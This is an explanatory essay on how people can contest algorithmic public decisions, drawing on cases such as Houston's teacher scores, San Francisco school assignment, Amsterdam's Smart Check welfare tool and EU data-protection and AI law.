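Several philosophers and designers think justification matters more than openness for people who want to contest a decision. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that contestability depends on understanding why a decision is correct rather than on seeing how the algorithm works. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, similarly hold that people need to see the rationale for a system. This view is persuasive for challenges to the rule but much less so for challenges to the data or the output, because a good reason for ranking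 households by need does not help a family find an error in its file.

Tajouri and colleagues also disagree with Henin and Le Métayer. They think a justification need not cite an external norm, but must aim to convince the person who receives it. Their evidence comes from French university admissions, where an earlier national system sometimes drew lots between equally good applicants for crowded courses. In December 2017 France's highest administrative court upheld a challenge to this rule, finding that it had no legal basis. A new platform, Parcoursup, replaced the system in 2018.

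Applicants turned down through Parcoursup now send about 23,000 appeals a year to the regional education authorities. A single university department can receive another 500 to 1,000 requests, and many applicants get a standard reply. Most of these applicants object because they believe a good student deserves a place on the course of her choice, not because they think the platform is illegal. Its designers can point out that it complies with the law, but that does not address the applicants' objection.

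Still, whether the applicant is convinced is a poor test for deciding an appeal. There are more good applicants than places, so some will be refused whatever reasons they are given, and a convincing reason can be false. Tajouri and colleagues describe a company that rejects job applicants from outside a rich neighbourhood and says it wants to support the local economy, when its real motive may be to keep out poorer people or ethnic minorities. A reviewer who checks decisions against a published standard is more likely to expose this than an applicant who has only the company's word.

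The applicants' objection is stronger when the standard itself is in dispute. According to *Transparency as design publicity*, officials should declare the choices behind an algorithm so that the public can debate and revise them, but they need not convince everyone. If no acceptable source of better information exists, the city could therefore defend a model that it knows will give 45 of its 150 homes to households that would have found one anyway. That may justify the model to voters, but it does little to justify it to a family that missed out.

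### Houston's secret teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated its teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved. The software company SAS compared the average improvement of each teacher's students with the state average. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, to get an index. Each teacher's index determined which of five categories they were in, and those below −2 were in the lowest.

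Suppose a teacher's students fell 3 points short of the average improvement. With a standard error of 1.4, her index would be −2.14, which is in the lowest category. With a standard error of 1.6, it would be −1.88, one category higher. To contest her rating, she would need the data and the method so she could check both the 3-point shortfall and the standard error.

She could get neither in full. SAS kept its program secret even from the district, which did not check the scores it received. The district admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. An expert working for the teachers could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the program than any teacher. The district had made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract and aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

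Even a teacher who found a mistake was unlikely to get it corrected quickly. The district told teachers that changing one teacher's information would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's reports. Since each score depended on the others, a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind all of them.

The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In May 2017 the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed one of their claims to go to trial (*Amended Summary Judgment Opinion*, 2017). The claim was that secret scoring denied them due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes away something like a secure job. The judge relied on a case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over a drug test and could not have their samples retested because the samples no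 longer existed. The district objected that the Constitution gave teachers no right to SAS's trade secrets. The judge answered that SAS could keep its secrets, but that the remedy for a policy of basing high-stakes decisions on them was to overturn the policy.

The teachers' challenge to the rule failed. They argued that the scores were volatile and biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes, and so had no rational link to good teaching. But one of their own experts accepted that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results, and the judge held that the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools.

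The two sides settled before trial. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. The district had already stopped calculating the scores. Because the settlement did not change the rule, a district that opened its program and shared its data could presumably still dismiss teachers on the same measure, even if the measure was crude.

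Houston's problem would be hard to solve by disclosure alone. To let one teacher check her score, the district would have had to share the test results of thousands of other teachers' students, which raises privacy concerns. An independent checker with access to everything could have recalculated disputed scores instead, but only if SAS had agreed. The invented city's points table avoids most of this problem because a household's score depends only on its own four facts, though its place on the list still depends on other households' scores.

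### Pooling records

People who face the same hidden rule can sometimes learn more about it together. Delivery workers challenged Shipt's new pay formula, without the company's help, by sending screenshots of their pay to the Shipt Calculator. A worker whose pay falls by two dollars on one order cannot tell whether the formula has changed or the order was unusual. With thousands of orders from many workers, the difference between the old and new formulas is much easier to see.

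Unlike Houston's teachers, the workers already held the relevant records and knew the old formula, so they had something to compare the new payments with. But pooled records may make the average loss look larger than it is, because workers who suspect that they have lost money are probably more likely to send in screenshots. The records also show what the company paid but not why.

Proof of a pay cut gives workers something to bargain with, though it does not oblige the company to reverse the cut. Adenuga and Dodge report that similar events at DoorDash, another delivery company, led to a new pay and tipping model and a class-action lawsuit. The researchers Irani and Silberman built a comparable tool, Turkopticon, for workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. The site gave workers no way to share information about the clients who commissioned the jobs. Murray-Rust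 and colleagues describe how workers used Turkopticon to warn one another about bad clients and to press collectively for better work.

If 200 households on the housing list shared their scores and four facts about themselves, a volunteer could work out the points table in an afternoon and spot any score that did not fit. Because those facts include details about disability and hospital visits, the households would need someone they trusted to hold the data. They would also have to find one another, which is harder for homeless families than for workers who use the same app.

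### Building a tool that people can challenge

Alfrink and his colleagues think organisations should plan for challenges from the start. Their framework for contestable design has five features, which could look like this in the housing department:

1. Built-in safeguards. A second, independent model scores every household, and a person examines the file whenever the two scores differ widely.
2. Interactive control. A caseworker can correct an entry or override a score, and a household can add facts that the form leaves out.
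3. Explanations. The department stores the entries, the cut-off and the version of the model behind each score, so that a reviewer can reproduce it. It also gives its reasons for the rule.
4. Requests for human review. A household, or someone acting for it, can put its case to a person who has the authority to change the result.
5. Tools for outside scrutiny. The department publishes how it built the model, how well the model performs and how its results compare with those of caseworkers working without it.

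The fourth feature is the easiest to provide in name only. A reviewer who sees the same screen as the caseworker will probably reach the same answer, so she needs other information and permission to act on it. She also has to respond to the household's arguments, because the framework treats contesting a decision as an exchange and not just a complaint. Individual appeals put the work on people who may have little time or confidence. The framework therefore recommends letting groups appeal together and publishing past cases, so that people can compare their treatment with others'.

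Besides providing these features, the organisation should assess possible harms before it builds anything, let affected people argue over the design, test the system during development, monitor it after launch, train the people who use it and accept outside oversight. The argument over the design matters most for challenges to the rule, because a parent who objects then that the form leaves out children's health can get it changed before any family loses its home as a result.

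The framework comes from a small set of academic papers, many of which proposed untested features. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) also acknowledge in *Envisioning Contestability Loops* that practitioners have evaluated little of this design knowledge. The framework is a reasonable checklist for a city, but there is little evidence about which items lead to more corrected mistakes.

Appeals also require staff time and homes. If a tenth of the city's 850 rejected households appealed and each review took three hours, the 85 reviews would take one person about seven weeks. A household that won in November would gain nothing if the city had already allocated the year's 150 homes by October. The city could hold back five homes for successful appeals and release any that remained in December, though five other households would then wait longer.

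### A policy debate drawn as a graph

People can also challenge a policy while officials are still considering it. *OMOUAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this, in which a person debates a policy with simulated stakeholders and all the arguments go into one graph.

The user begins by entering a claim, such as "the district should start its high schools at 8:40 or later". She then picks the personas who will take part and the goals to judge the claim against, which might come from the United Nations' list of development goals. A persona is a short description of a character's three to five values, the kinds of evidence it accepts and how cautiously it reasons. It may represent an affected group such as bus drivers, an expert who argues only from evidence, or a devil's advocate who only attacks.

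A language model writes each persona's arguments, attaches them to the claim or to other arguments as supports or attacks, and gives each one a base score between 0 and 1. The score reflects how much evidence the persona finds for a statement of fact or a prediction, or how far the persona's values favour a statement about what ought to happen. The user can add arguments in her own words and confirm where they belong, and their base scores depend on how confident she says she is. The claim starts at a neutral 0.5.

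Ordinary software then calculates how strong each argument is once its supports and attacks count. The user can choose between several rules for this, including one called DF-QuAD, published in 2016. It first combines the strengths of all the supports, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, into a single number:

*S* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…

It combines the attacks into a number *A* in the same way. An argument with base score *b* then has the strength

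*b* + (1 − *b*)(*S* − *A*) if *S* is at least as large as *A*,

*b* − *b*(*A* − *S*) if *A* is larger.

Suppose the claim about high schools has one support, that teenagers would sleep more, with a strength of 0.8. It has two attacks: that buses would cost more (0.6) and that students would have less time for jobs after school (0.5). The table shows the result and then two ways a user could improve it.

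| | Supports, *S* | Attacks, *A* | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.8 | 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.5 |
| She adds a support of 0.5: fewer students would arrive late | 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 |
| Instead, she attacks the point about buses with a strength of 0.5: schools could share them | 0.8 | 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575 |

In the last row, her objection lowers the strength of the argument about buses from 0.6 to 0.3, which raises the claim's strength. Here, answering an opponent's argument raises it more than adding a new argument of the same strength would.

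### What the calculation guarantees

The calculation shows exactly how the tool reached the final number. Anyone can trace 0.55 back to four arguments and their scores and check the arithmetic by hand. The reasons a language model gives for its own answer may not reflect how it reached that answer.

Vasileiou and colleagues also say that a user's intervention always moves the verdict in the direction she intends. With DF-QuAD, the verdict never moves the other way, but it may not move at all. If one attack already has a strength of 1, the combined attack strength *A* stays at 1 however many more attacks anyone adds.

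The arguments can still be false and the starting scores unfair. If the language model had given the point about buses 0.9 instead of 0.6, the claim would have started at 0.425 instead of 0.5, with the same arguments on both sides. If it had put the point about sleep into the graph twice in different words, each time at 0.8, the claim would have started at 0.58, because the rule cannot detect repetition. The rule also treats a score of 0.8 for strong evidence the same as 0.8 for a persona's strong feelings, so a user who looks only at the final number cannot tell whether facts or values produced it.

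The personas are another reason for caution, because a simulated bus driver may not raise what real drivers care about. Vasileiou and colleagues warn that the arguments reflect the biases of the language models, and they want experts to evaluate the results before anyone uses them in a real decision. They report no study with users, so it is unknown whether the graph helps people find weak arguments or whether people would simply trust the number at the top.

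Actual parents and drivers can contest the system's output only if the district lets them add arguments and the school board has to respond to the result. As a simple first test of the personas, the district could ask 20 drivers to write down their objections to a new timetable before they see the simulated driver's objections, then count how many the persona missed.

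## Alignment when stakeholders disagree

A tool with one user can pursue what that user wants. When parents, bus drivers and the transport office want different things from a school timetable, no objective matches all their aims. Debate can bring out every objection, but the optimiser still needs a single objective function, so somebody has to decide whose aims count and by how much. Many of the people affected may disagree with that decision even if the tool implements it perfectly, so alignment also depends on how people choose the objective.

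### Aims that politicians leave vague

Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, argue that having to make objectives explicit may expose trade-offs that used to be implicit. Coyle develops the point in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*. Many policies are compromises between people who support the same action for different reasons. People who disagree about whether prison should punish or reform can still agree on sentencing guidelines. Similarly, a government can set criteria for emergency business loans without deciding whether it mainly wants to save jobs or get its money back. But whoever trains a program to choose which firms to fund has to specify the goal, because the firm with the most employees may not be the one most likely to repay.

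The invented city's council might have agreed to house "the households in greatest need". One councillor meant the people who had been homeless longest, another meant families with young children, and a third meant people likely to die on the street. All three could vote for the budget because the phrase fit each meaning. When the housing department ordered a model, an analyst chose "still homeless in a year" as the outcome to predict because the city had records of it. That choice settled the councillors' disagreement, possibly without any of them noticing.

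Stating the objective openly gives people a chance to object before it does harm. According to Coyle, before the A-level algorithm ran, the British government had not publicly stated that it aimed to prevent grade inflation. If it had, statisticians might have warned of the harm to good pupils at weaker schools. Many pupils at private schools avoided this harm because the algorithm left out small classes, which had too few results to use.

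An explicit objective can also be adjusted to include a second aim. Coyle cites a model suggesting that if algorithms decided bail, 40 percent fewer people would be in prison, with no increase in reoffending. But the same algorithm might refuse bail to a higher proportion of people from minorities. Some scholars reply that a court could require bail to be granted to equal proportions of each group, and that the algorithm would still do better than judges.

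Kidney transplants in the United States are a more encouraging case. In the early 2000s the allocation system took account of time on the waiting list and the extra years of life a patient could expect. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on AI and public debate, describes objections that the system might be unfair to old people and might overlook urgent cases. After many rounds of consultation, a new formula weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. According to the essay, the process took 20 years, and few housing departments could wait that long.

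However, such honesty may break up a coalition. If the third councillor learns that the model does not look for people at risk of dying, he may vote against the whole budget, and fewer households will get homes. Coyle also doubts that forcing officials to state objectives would settle conflicts in policing or welfare, where many people distrust the institution itself, and she would make institutions trustworthy first.

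But a vague aim also harms people. If the council doesn't define need, each caseworker has to, and a family's chance of a home depends on which caseworker handles its file. That inconsistency is hard to see, so nobody has to defend it. On balance, the case for stating the objective seems stronger wherever a model will apply it to everyone, since building the model already requires a specific definition and only the public would be unaware of it.

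The council could keep some of its compromise by agreeing on a rule instead of an aim, as legislators do with sentencing guidelines. Councillors could negotiate a points table, with four points for each month without a home and five for each child, without agreeing on what the total measures. Only a model that learns its weights from data needs an outcome to predict. The drawback is that nobody could test the table's accuracy, because it would not predict anything.

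### Three schedules and one weight

Suppose the school district's optimiser has found three new schedules and scored each for cost and disruption, with lower scores being better. It combines the scores as

total = *w* × cost + (1 − *w*) × disruption

where *w* is now the weight on cost, between 0 and 1, and it proposes the schedule with the lowest total.

| Schedule | Cost | Disruption | Total if *w* = 0.7 | Total if *w* = 0.5 | Total if *w* = 0.3 |
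|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | 25 | 35 | 45 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 10 | 45 | 35 | 25 |

A wins whenever the weight on cost is above 0.6, and C wins whenever it is below 0.4. Between those values B wins.

If the district sets the weight at 0.7, it can accurately tell parents that schedule A has the lowest total, 25, with 7 points from cost and 18 from disruption. But this explanation leaves out the political choice, which was the weight. A parent could easily conclude that the computer had found the best schedule, when a different weight would have produced B or C.

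Publishing the weight alone would not be enough, because its effect depends on the scales. Suppose the planner counts every minute of disruption as two points instead of one. The disruption scores double to 120, 60 and 20, and the winner changes from B to C even though the weight is still 0.5.

The school board would benefit more from knowing that, on the original scales, B wins at any weight from 0.4 to 0.6. Members who could never agree on an exact weight may still agree on a schedule. Even a member who favours a weight of 0.7 and one who favours 0.3 would both rank B second, only five points behind their first choices. Making the objective explicit can therefore help members find a compromise, although it can also undo one.

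A weighted total can also hide a compromise. If B scored 40 on both measures, its total would be 40 at every weight, and either A or C would always score higher. The optimiser would never propose B, even though the same two members would still rank it second. The board needs to see compromise schedules as well as the one with the highest total.

### A school district that stated its values

In 2011, San Francisco's school district began using an algorithm to assign children to schools. The district's policy set three clear goals, listed in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021): to reverse racial isolation and the concentration of underserved students in the same schools, to give equitable access to opportunities, and to be transparent at every stage. In December 2018, the school board voted to replace the algorithm. Segregation had increased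 since its introduction, and many parents were unhappy with it.

Families ranked as many schools as they liked. If an elementary school had too few places, siblings of its pupils came first, followed by children from the neighbourhoods whose schools had the lowest test scores. The algorithm then looked for an assignment in which no child could get a school she preferred without another child getting one she liked less. In theory, families could not gain by misreporting their preferences.

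That objective is to satisfy individual preferences, and it does not include the mix of pupils in a school. Families' preferences in San Francisco were already divided by race and income, so satisfying them could not produce mixed schools. The priority for poorer-performing neighbourhoods could help only if enough families from those neighbourhoods applied to schools elsewhere.

The priority was a success by the algorithm's measure. In 2017, 96 percent of kindergarten applicants with it got their first choice, compared with 58 percent of the others. But the children with the priority enrolled in schools where, on average, 45 percent of third-graders met the state's standard in English, compared with 57 percent at other children's schools. The average for schools in their own neighbourhoods was lower still, at about 32 percent. A first choice is worth less to a family that can choose only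 among schools it can reach. One parent without a car recalled a counsellor suggesting a school three blocks uphill for a kindergartner with special needs.

The district also fell short of its aim of transparency, although the algorithm was a fully defined procedure that anyone could in principle explain. None of the 13 parents whom Robertson and her colleagues interviewed felt they clearly understood it. Parents called it "the lottery", and many believed it was mostly random, although chance only broke ties. They most wanted to know their child's likelihood of getting into a particular school, which depends on what every other family chooses.

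The interviews included few low-income families and too few Black and Hispanic ones, so they do not show why those families ranked schools as they did. The rise in segregation also does not prove that the algorithm caused it. Even so, the mismatch between the first goal and the algorithm's objective is clear. To pursue mixed schools directly, the district would have had to refuse some families the schools they wanted, and listing its goals side by side let it avoid saying so.

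The disagreement would have remained under any algorithm. Parents near popular schools wanted guaranteed local places, but about three-quarters of the children with neighbourhood priority enrolled outside the areas it covered. Assigning everyone to the nearest school would have prevented those children from enrolling elsewhere.

### Models that vote for people

A charity in Pittsburgh let the people involved set the objective themselves. 412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Staff chose each destination by hand, and 20 percent of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organisation spares the volunteers, but donors tend to be in richer areas. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, describe a method for settling this trade-off:

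1. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation, given facts such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last delivery.
2. A program fitted a weighted sum to the answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule and keep whichever model they thought represented them better.
3. For each donation, everyone's model ranked all the possible recipients.
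4. A voting method called the Borda rule combined the rankings. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none.
5. A member of staff saw the top twelve recipients, with each group's average ranking, and made the decision.

The same rule could choose among the three school schedules. A transport officer who puts a weight of 0.7 on cost ranks them A, B, C. A principal with a weight of 0.55 ranks them B, A, C, and a parent with a weight of 0.3 ranks them C, B, A. The Borda scores are 3 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, so B wins. But if the transport officer had three votes, A would beat B by 7 to 6. A district that votes to avoid choosing a single weight for cost therefore still has to decide how much each person's vote counts.

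The charity's participants also faced that choice. On average, they gave 46 percent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 percent to the recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Most thought the staff deserved the largest share because staff knew the whole operation.

The researchers ran the combined model on 1,760 past donations. It spread them more evenly than the staff had, scoring 42 against their 68 on the Gini index, where 0 means every organisation gets the same number and 100 means one gets everything. It also sent more food to poorer areas, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These simulation results are good, but they do not show that participation produced them. The staff's choices were skewed partly because they tended to remember organisations they had used recently, so almost any program that considered the whole list would have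 been more even, and random selection scored 32. The researchers did not test a model whose weights they had chosen themselves.

Participation changed what people knew about one another. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about driving time, but the models showed that volunteers' priorities varied a good deal. One volunteer saw that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair, but *WeBuildAI* reports that she trusted the charity less. Coyle's worry about exposing disagreements is therefore realistic, even in a small group who all want to feed the hungry.

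A person's aims can also shift depending on how they are asked about them. One staff member wrote a rule that favoured poorer areas, but her answers to the paired questions favoured short trips. She kept the model based on her answers because it seemed more practical. If the researchers had only asked her for a rule, her vote would have favoured poorer areas instead.

Nearly all of the 23 people who began the study were white, and the clients who ate the food did not take part. The researchers reasoned that clients knew little about how deliveries worked, so they let staff of the recipient organisations speak for the clients.

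### Common ground and its limits

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, tries to write statements that people with different views can all endorse. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were ballots in an election and shows the group the leading statements. Members vote, criticise the winner and then vote on revised versions.

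*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, reports experiments with 5,734 people. Participants preferred AI-written statements to those of human mediators in 56 percent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. They found the AI's statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's view, and about equally good at including the minority's. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The AI's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave minorities somewhat more weight.

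The system's designers can adjust how it counts the predicted votes, for example to protect minorities, but this cannot fully correct for inaccurate predictions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that the model may misinterpret people who struggle to put their views in writing or do not use standard English. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, adds that AI should support the human relationships in a discussion.

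For a policy tool, the harder problem is turning a statement people agree on into an objective the tool can optimise. A whole school board might endorse "we should respect families' routines while spending public money carefully", but the optimiser would still need a value for *w*. Agreement on wording may bring back the vagueness that the tool ruled out by requiring a number.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,000 simulated discussions in which AI agents representing invented people drafted rules for groups of AI systems. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Real disagreements appeared when the researchers made the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another. Simulated people may be more agreeable than real ones,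 but requiring trade-offs is a good way to test for agreement in any consultation. For example, a school district that wants to know whether parents agree should ask them to choose between competing options.

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats disagreement as a result worth reporting. A language model proposes a set of stakeholders, each with a demographic background and a set of values. These simulated stakeholders then make proposals and object to one another's. Each objection must quote the argument it attacks, and a stakeholder who doesn't answer an objection concedes the point. If the debate ends without agreement, the report gives each position, the reasons for it and its likely effects, judged by several standards such as the UN's development goals. OMOUAI, by contrast, reduces a debate to one number for the strength of a claim.

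On the three schedules, such a report might show the board that the transport office's persona prefers A, the parents' persona prefers C, and no argument changed either preference. That would at least stop the board from mistaking its choice for a technical one. However, the report can be no better than its list of stakeholders, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues note that later stages cannot recover a perspective that the list omits. They also caution against treating the results as a public consultation. They report no trial with officials, so it is unknown whether listing unresolved disagreements improves decisions or merely delays them.

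### Agents that speak for people

An AI agent can also represent a real person. Anthis and colleagues had 746 Americans each try three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety. In one, the person joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed the person and then spoke for them in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone, based on that interview and four mock interviews.

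People rated their satisfaction with direct discussion at an average of 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for representation by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Agents therefore closed about half of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. They closed 68 percent of it on a longer satisfaction questionnaire and 82 percent on a fairness questionnaire. Most people thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one wrote that it was "steamrolled". The other speakers in the direct discussion were also AI, so these results don't compare agents with a meeting of human beings. Participants split evenly when asked which of those two they would prefer.

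A representative can satisfy its owner and still get her less than her share. In 5,947 further discussions among simulated people, the researchers measured influence by comparing each person's preferred budget with the final one. They subtracted half the sum of the absolute differences from 100. Someone who wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and got 25 percent for each priority, would score 80.

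Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for exact percentages. Exaggerating the percentages helped less than stating them honestly. Agents also had more influence when they spoke later in a round. Influence varied by language model too, with Claude Opus 5 gaining the most and Mistral Large the least. So even if a district gave every parent one agent, parents who learned how to instruct their agents, or could pay for better ones, would have more influence over the timetable. The district could reduce this inequality by supplying the same model to everyone, limiting the length of messages and changing the speaking order, but nobody has yet tested whether these measures work.

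Participants also changed their minds slightly less when an agent spoke for them. Their preferred budgets moved by 13.9 percentage points on average, compared with 15.4 after direct discussion. A change of mind is not always an improvement, but a parent who never hears a bus driver's objection has less reason to reconsider.

### How well people guess one another's views

Several of these methods rely on someone to stand in for the people affected. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain to test how well people can do this. In two of the three surveys, participants imagined an AI program that handled benefit claims faster than public servants but wrongly rejected more of them. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely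 the AI).

Benefit recipients were less willing than other people to let the AI decide, by about six points in both countries. People not on benefits overestimated recipients' willingness by 6.4 points in the American survey and 4.2 in the British one, even though British participants could earn money for accurate guesses. Recipients underestimated other people's willingness by 4.8 points in the American survey and were about right in the British one. In Britain, having claimed other benefits in the past or knowing a current recipient made no detectable difference to the guesses.

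These gaps are modest on a 100-point scale, but averaging opinions puts recipients at a disadvantage. Recipients made up about a fifth of the American sample, so the overall average was roughly one point from non-recipients' views and almost five from recipients' views. A government that tuned a tool to average opinion would mostly be following people who will never depend on it.

The third survey asked Americans to choose between AI programs. Recipients cared nearly as much as others about wrongful rejections, but only about half as much about speed. A well-meaning official who assumes that recipients care most about speed could therefore choose the wrong trade-off.

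Dong and colleagues tested the guesses of people, not language models, and staff who work with recipients every day may guess more accurately than the public. But somebody still has to judge whether a simulated benefit recipient is realistic, and judges who have never claimed benefits may approve one that is too ready to accept AI.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a welfare tool, Smart Check, that would address many of the usual objections. It picked out benefit applications that might need further investigation, a job that staff had done by hand. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, avoid bias and do better than its caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city chose an interpretable model with 15 features. The city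 also consulted the Participatieraad, a citizen council on work and income, about the tool's design and use, according to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024).

The tool could not reject anyone. An employee checked each flagged application, a second investigated it if necessary, and a third made the decision. But an investigation could itself be distressing, since officials could demand bank statements or visit people's homes.

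The city had to decide what avoiding bias meant. Results for its first model show why people could disagree.

| Share of applicants | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

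The model disadvantaged Dutch citizens by the third measure and everyone else by the other three. When groups differ in how often an investigation is warranted, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The choice was explicit and defensible, but someone who cared most about what a flag meant for each person flagged would have chosen the third.

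The engineers then changed how much each past case counted in training, to remove the bias against applicants with non-Western nationalities. This nearly eliminated the gap on the city's chosen measure. Nobody had tried to protect full-time parents, and the model became less fair to them by another measure.

In mid-2023 the city used the revised model on real applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. In November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the pilot.

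Being able to read the model did not prevent any of this. An official could see which facts had raised an applicant's score, but not whether past investigators had judged such applicants fairly, or whether new applicants would resemble the old ones. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff had flagged only about 7 percent of benefit recipients. Lighthouse Reports suggests the threshold was too low, which the city could have fixed, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

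One failed pilot is weak evidence against interpretable models or consultation in general. The city did not run an opaque model for comparison, and such a model would have learned from the same questionable labels. The pilot also did not measure whether the citizen council's advice improved the tool. Advising on how to design and use a tool is also different from voting on whether to have it, and an applicant who objects to any such screening would object even to an even-handed version.

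The pilot does show the value of testable aims. The city had said it wanted fewer investigations and less bias, so it could tell that it had achieved neither, and it ended the pilot. It also ran the journalists' tests on data it could not legally share, so outsiders could examine the results. The city's public record is less informative. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the tool as out of use but gives no reason for ending it, and still lists fairer treatment and better judgement than staff among the tool's advantages.

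## Legal duties and testable requirements

Amsterdam set its own goals for Smart Check. European law also sets requirements for tools of this kind, regardless of a city's goals, but it rarely specifies numerical thresholds. To check whether its tool complies, a public body has to turn the legal wording into its own tests.

### A ten-euro phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain a copy of the data an organisation holds about them and have mistakes corrected. When a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase whose meaning lawyers disputed for years.

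The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of that dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a bad credit risk. The credit agency sent her a score and said it had given certain facts about her equal weight. But this information suggested her credit was very good, so it could not explain the refusal. The agency claimed that anything more was a trade secret. An Austrian court ordered it to explain, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the order, decided the agency had already done enough.

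The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that requirement, and the complexity of the calculation did not excuse the agency from explaining it. The Court thought it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

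That last suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation. The words "actually applied" are more demanding. On a strict reading, a post-hoc explanation that misdescribes the model for one person in ten would breach the duty to that person, even if it sounded plausible. The Court did not discuss such methods, so this reading is untested.

CK would still have trouble checking what the agency told her. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she needed the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that produce the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not adopt this list, but it ruled that an agency claiming a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person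 may see. It also found that an Austrian law normally denying access whenever a trade secret was at stake was incompatible with the GDPR. Houston's teachers had no such authority to turn to when the company that produced their scores kept its program secret.

### When advice counts as a decision

The right to an explanation of the logic covers decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing, which seems to exclude every decision-support tool. The Court narrowed this gap in an earlier ruling, from 2023, on the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains.

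The Court set no numerical threshold for "draws strongly". If the invented city were in the EU and its override log showed that caseworkers hardly ever departed from the ranking, a rejected household could argue that the score had in effect decided its case. The log would be better evidence of how caseworkers used the score than their signatures on the files. But a court might treat the city differently from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA sold its scores to other companies and the city would be using its own model.

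Public bodies also differ from phone companies in the safeguards they must provide. The GDPR guarantees at least a human review and a chance to contest the result when a contract or a person's consent permits an automated decision. Public bodies will often rely on a national law instead, and that law must provide its own suitable safeguards. A household's route of appeal could therefore vary between countries.

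If the household loses the argument about "solely", it still has the right to a copy of its file. That right may be the more useful one for a family whose hospital visit is missing from the file.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems that it classifies as high-risk, and this classification does not depend on whether decisions are solely automated. The high-risk list, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. A model that ranks homeless households for housing very probably belongs on the list.

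The Act exempts some listed systems that play a minor role, but AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, notes that the exemption never covers a system that profiles individuals. Profiling includes using personal data to assess someone's health or economic situation, so the housing model would not be exempt even if it only prepared a file for a caseworker. A points table that councillors wrote by hand may not count as AI, so the Act might not cover it.

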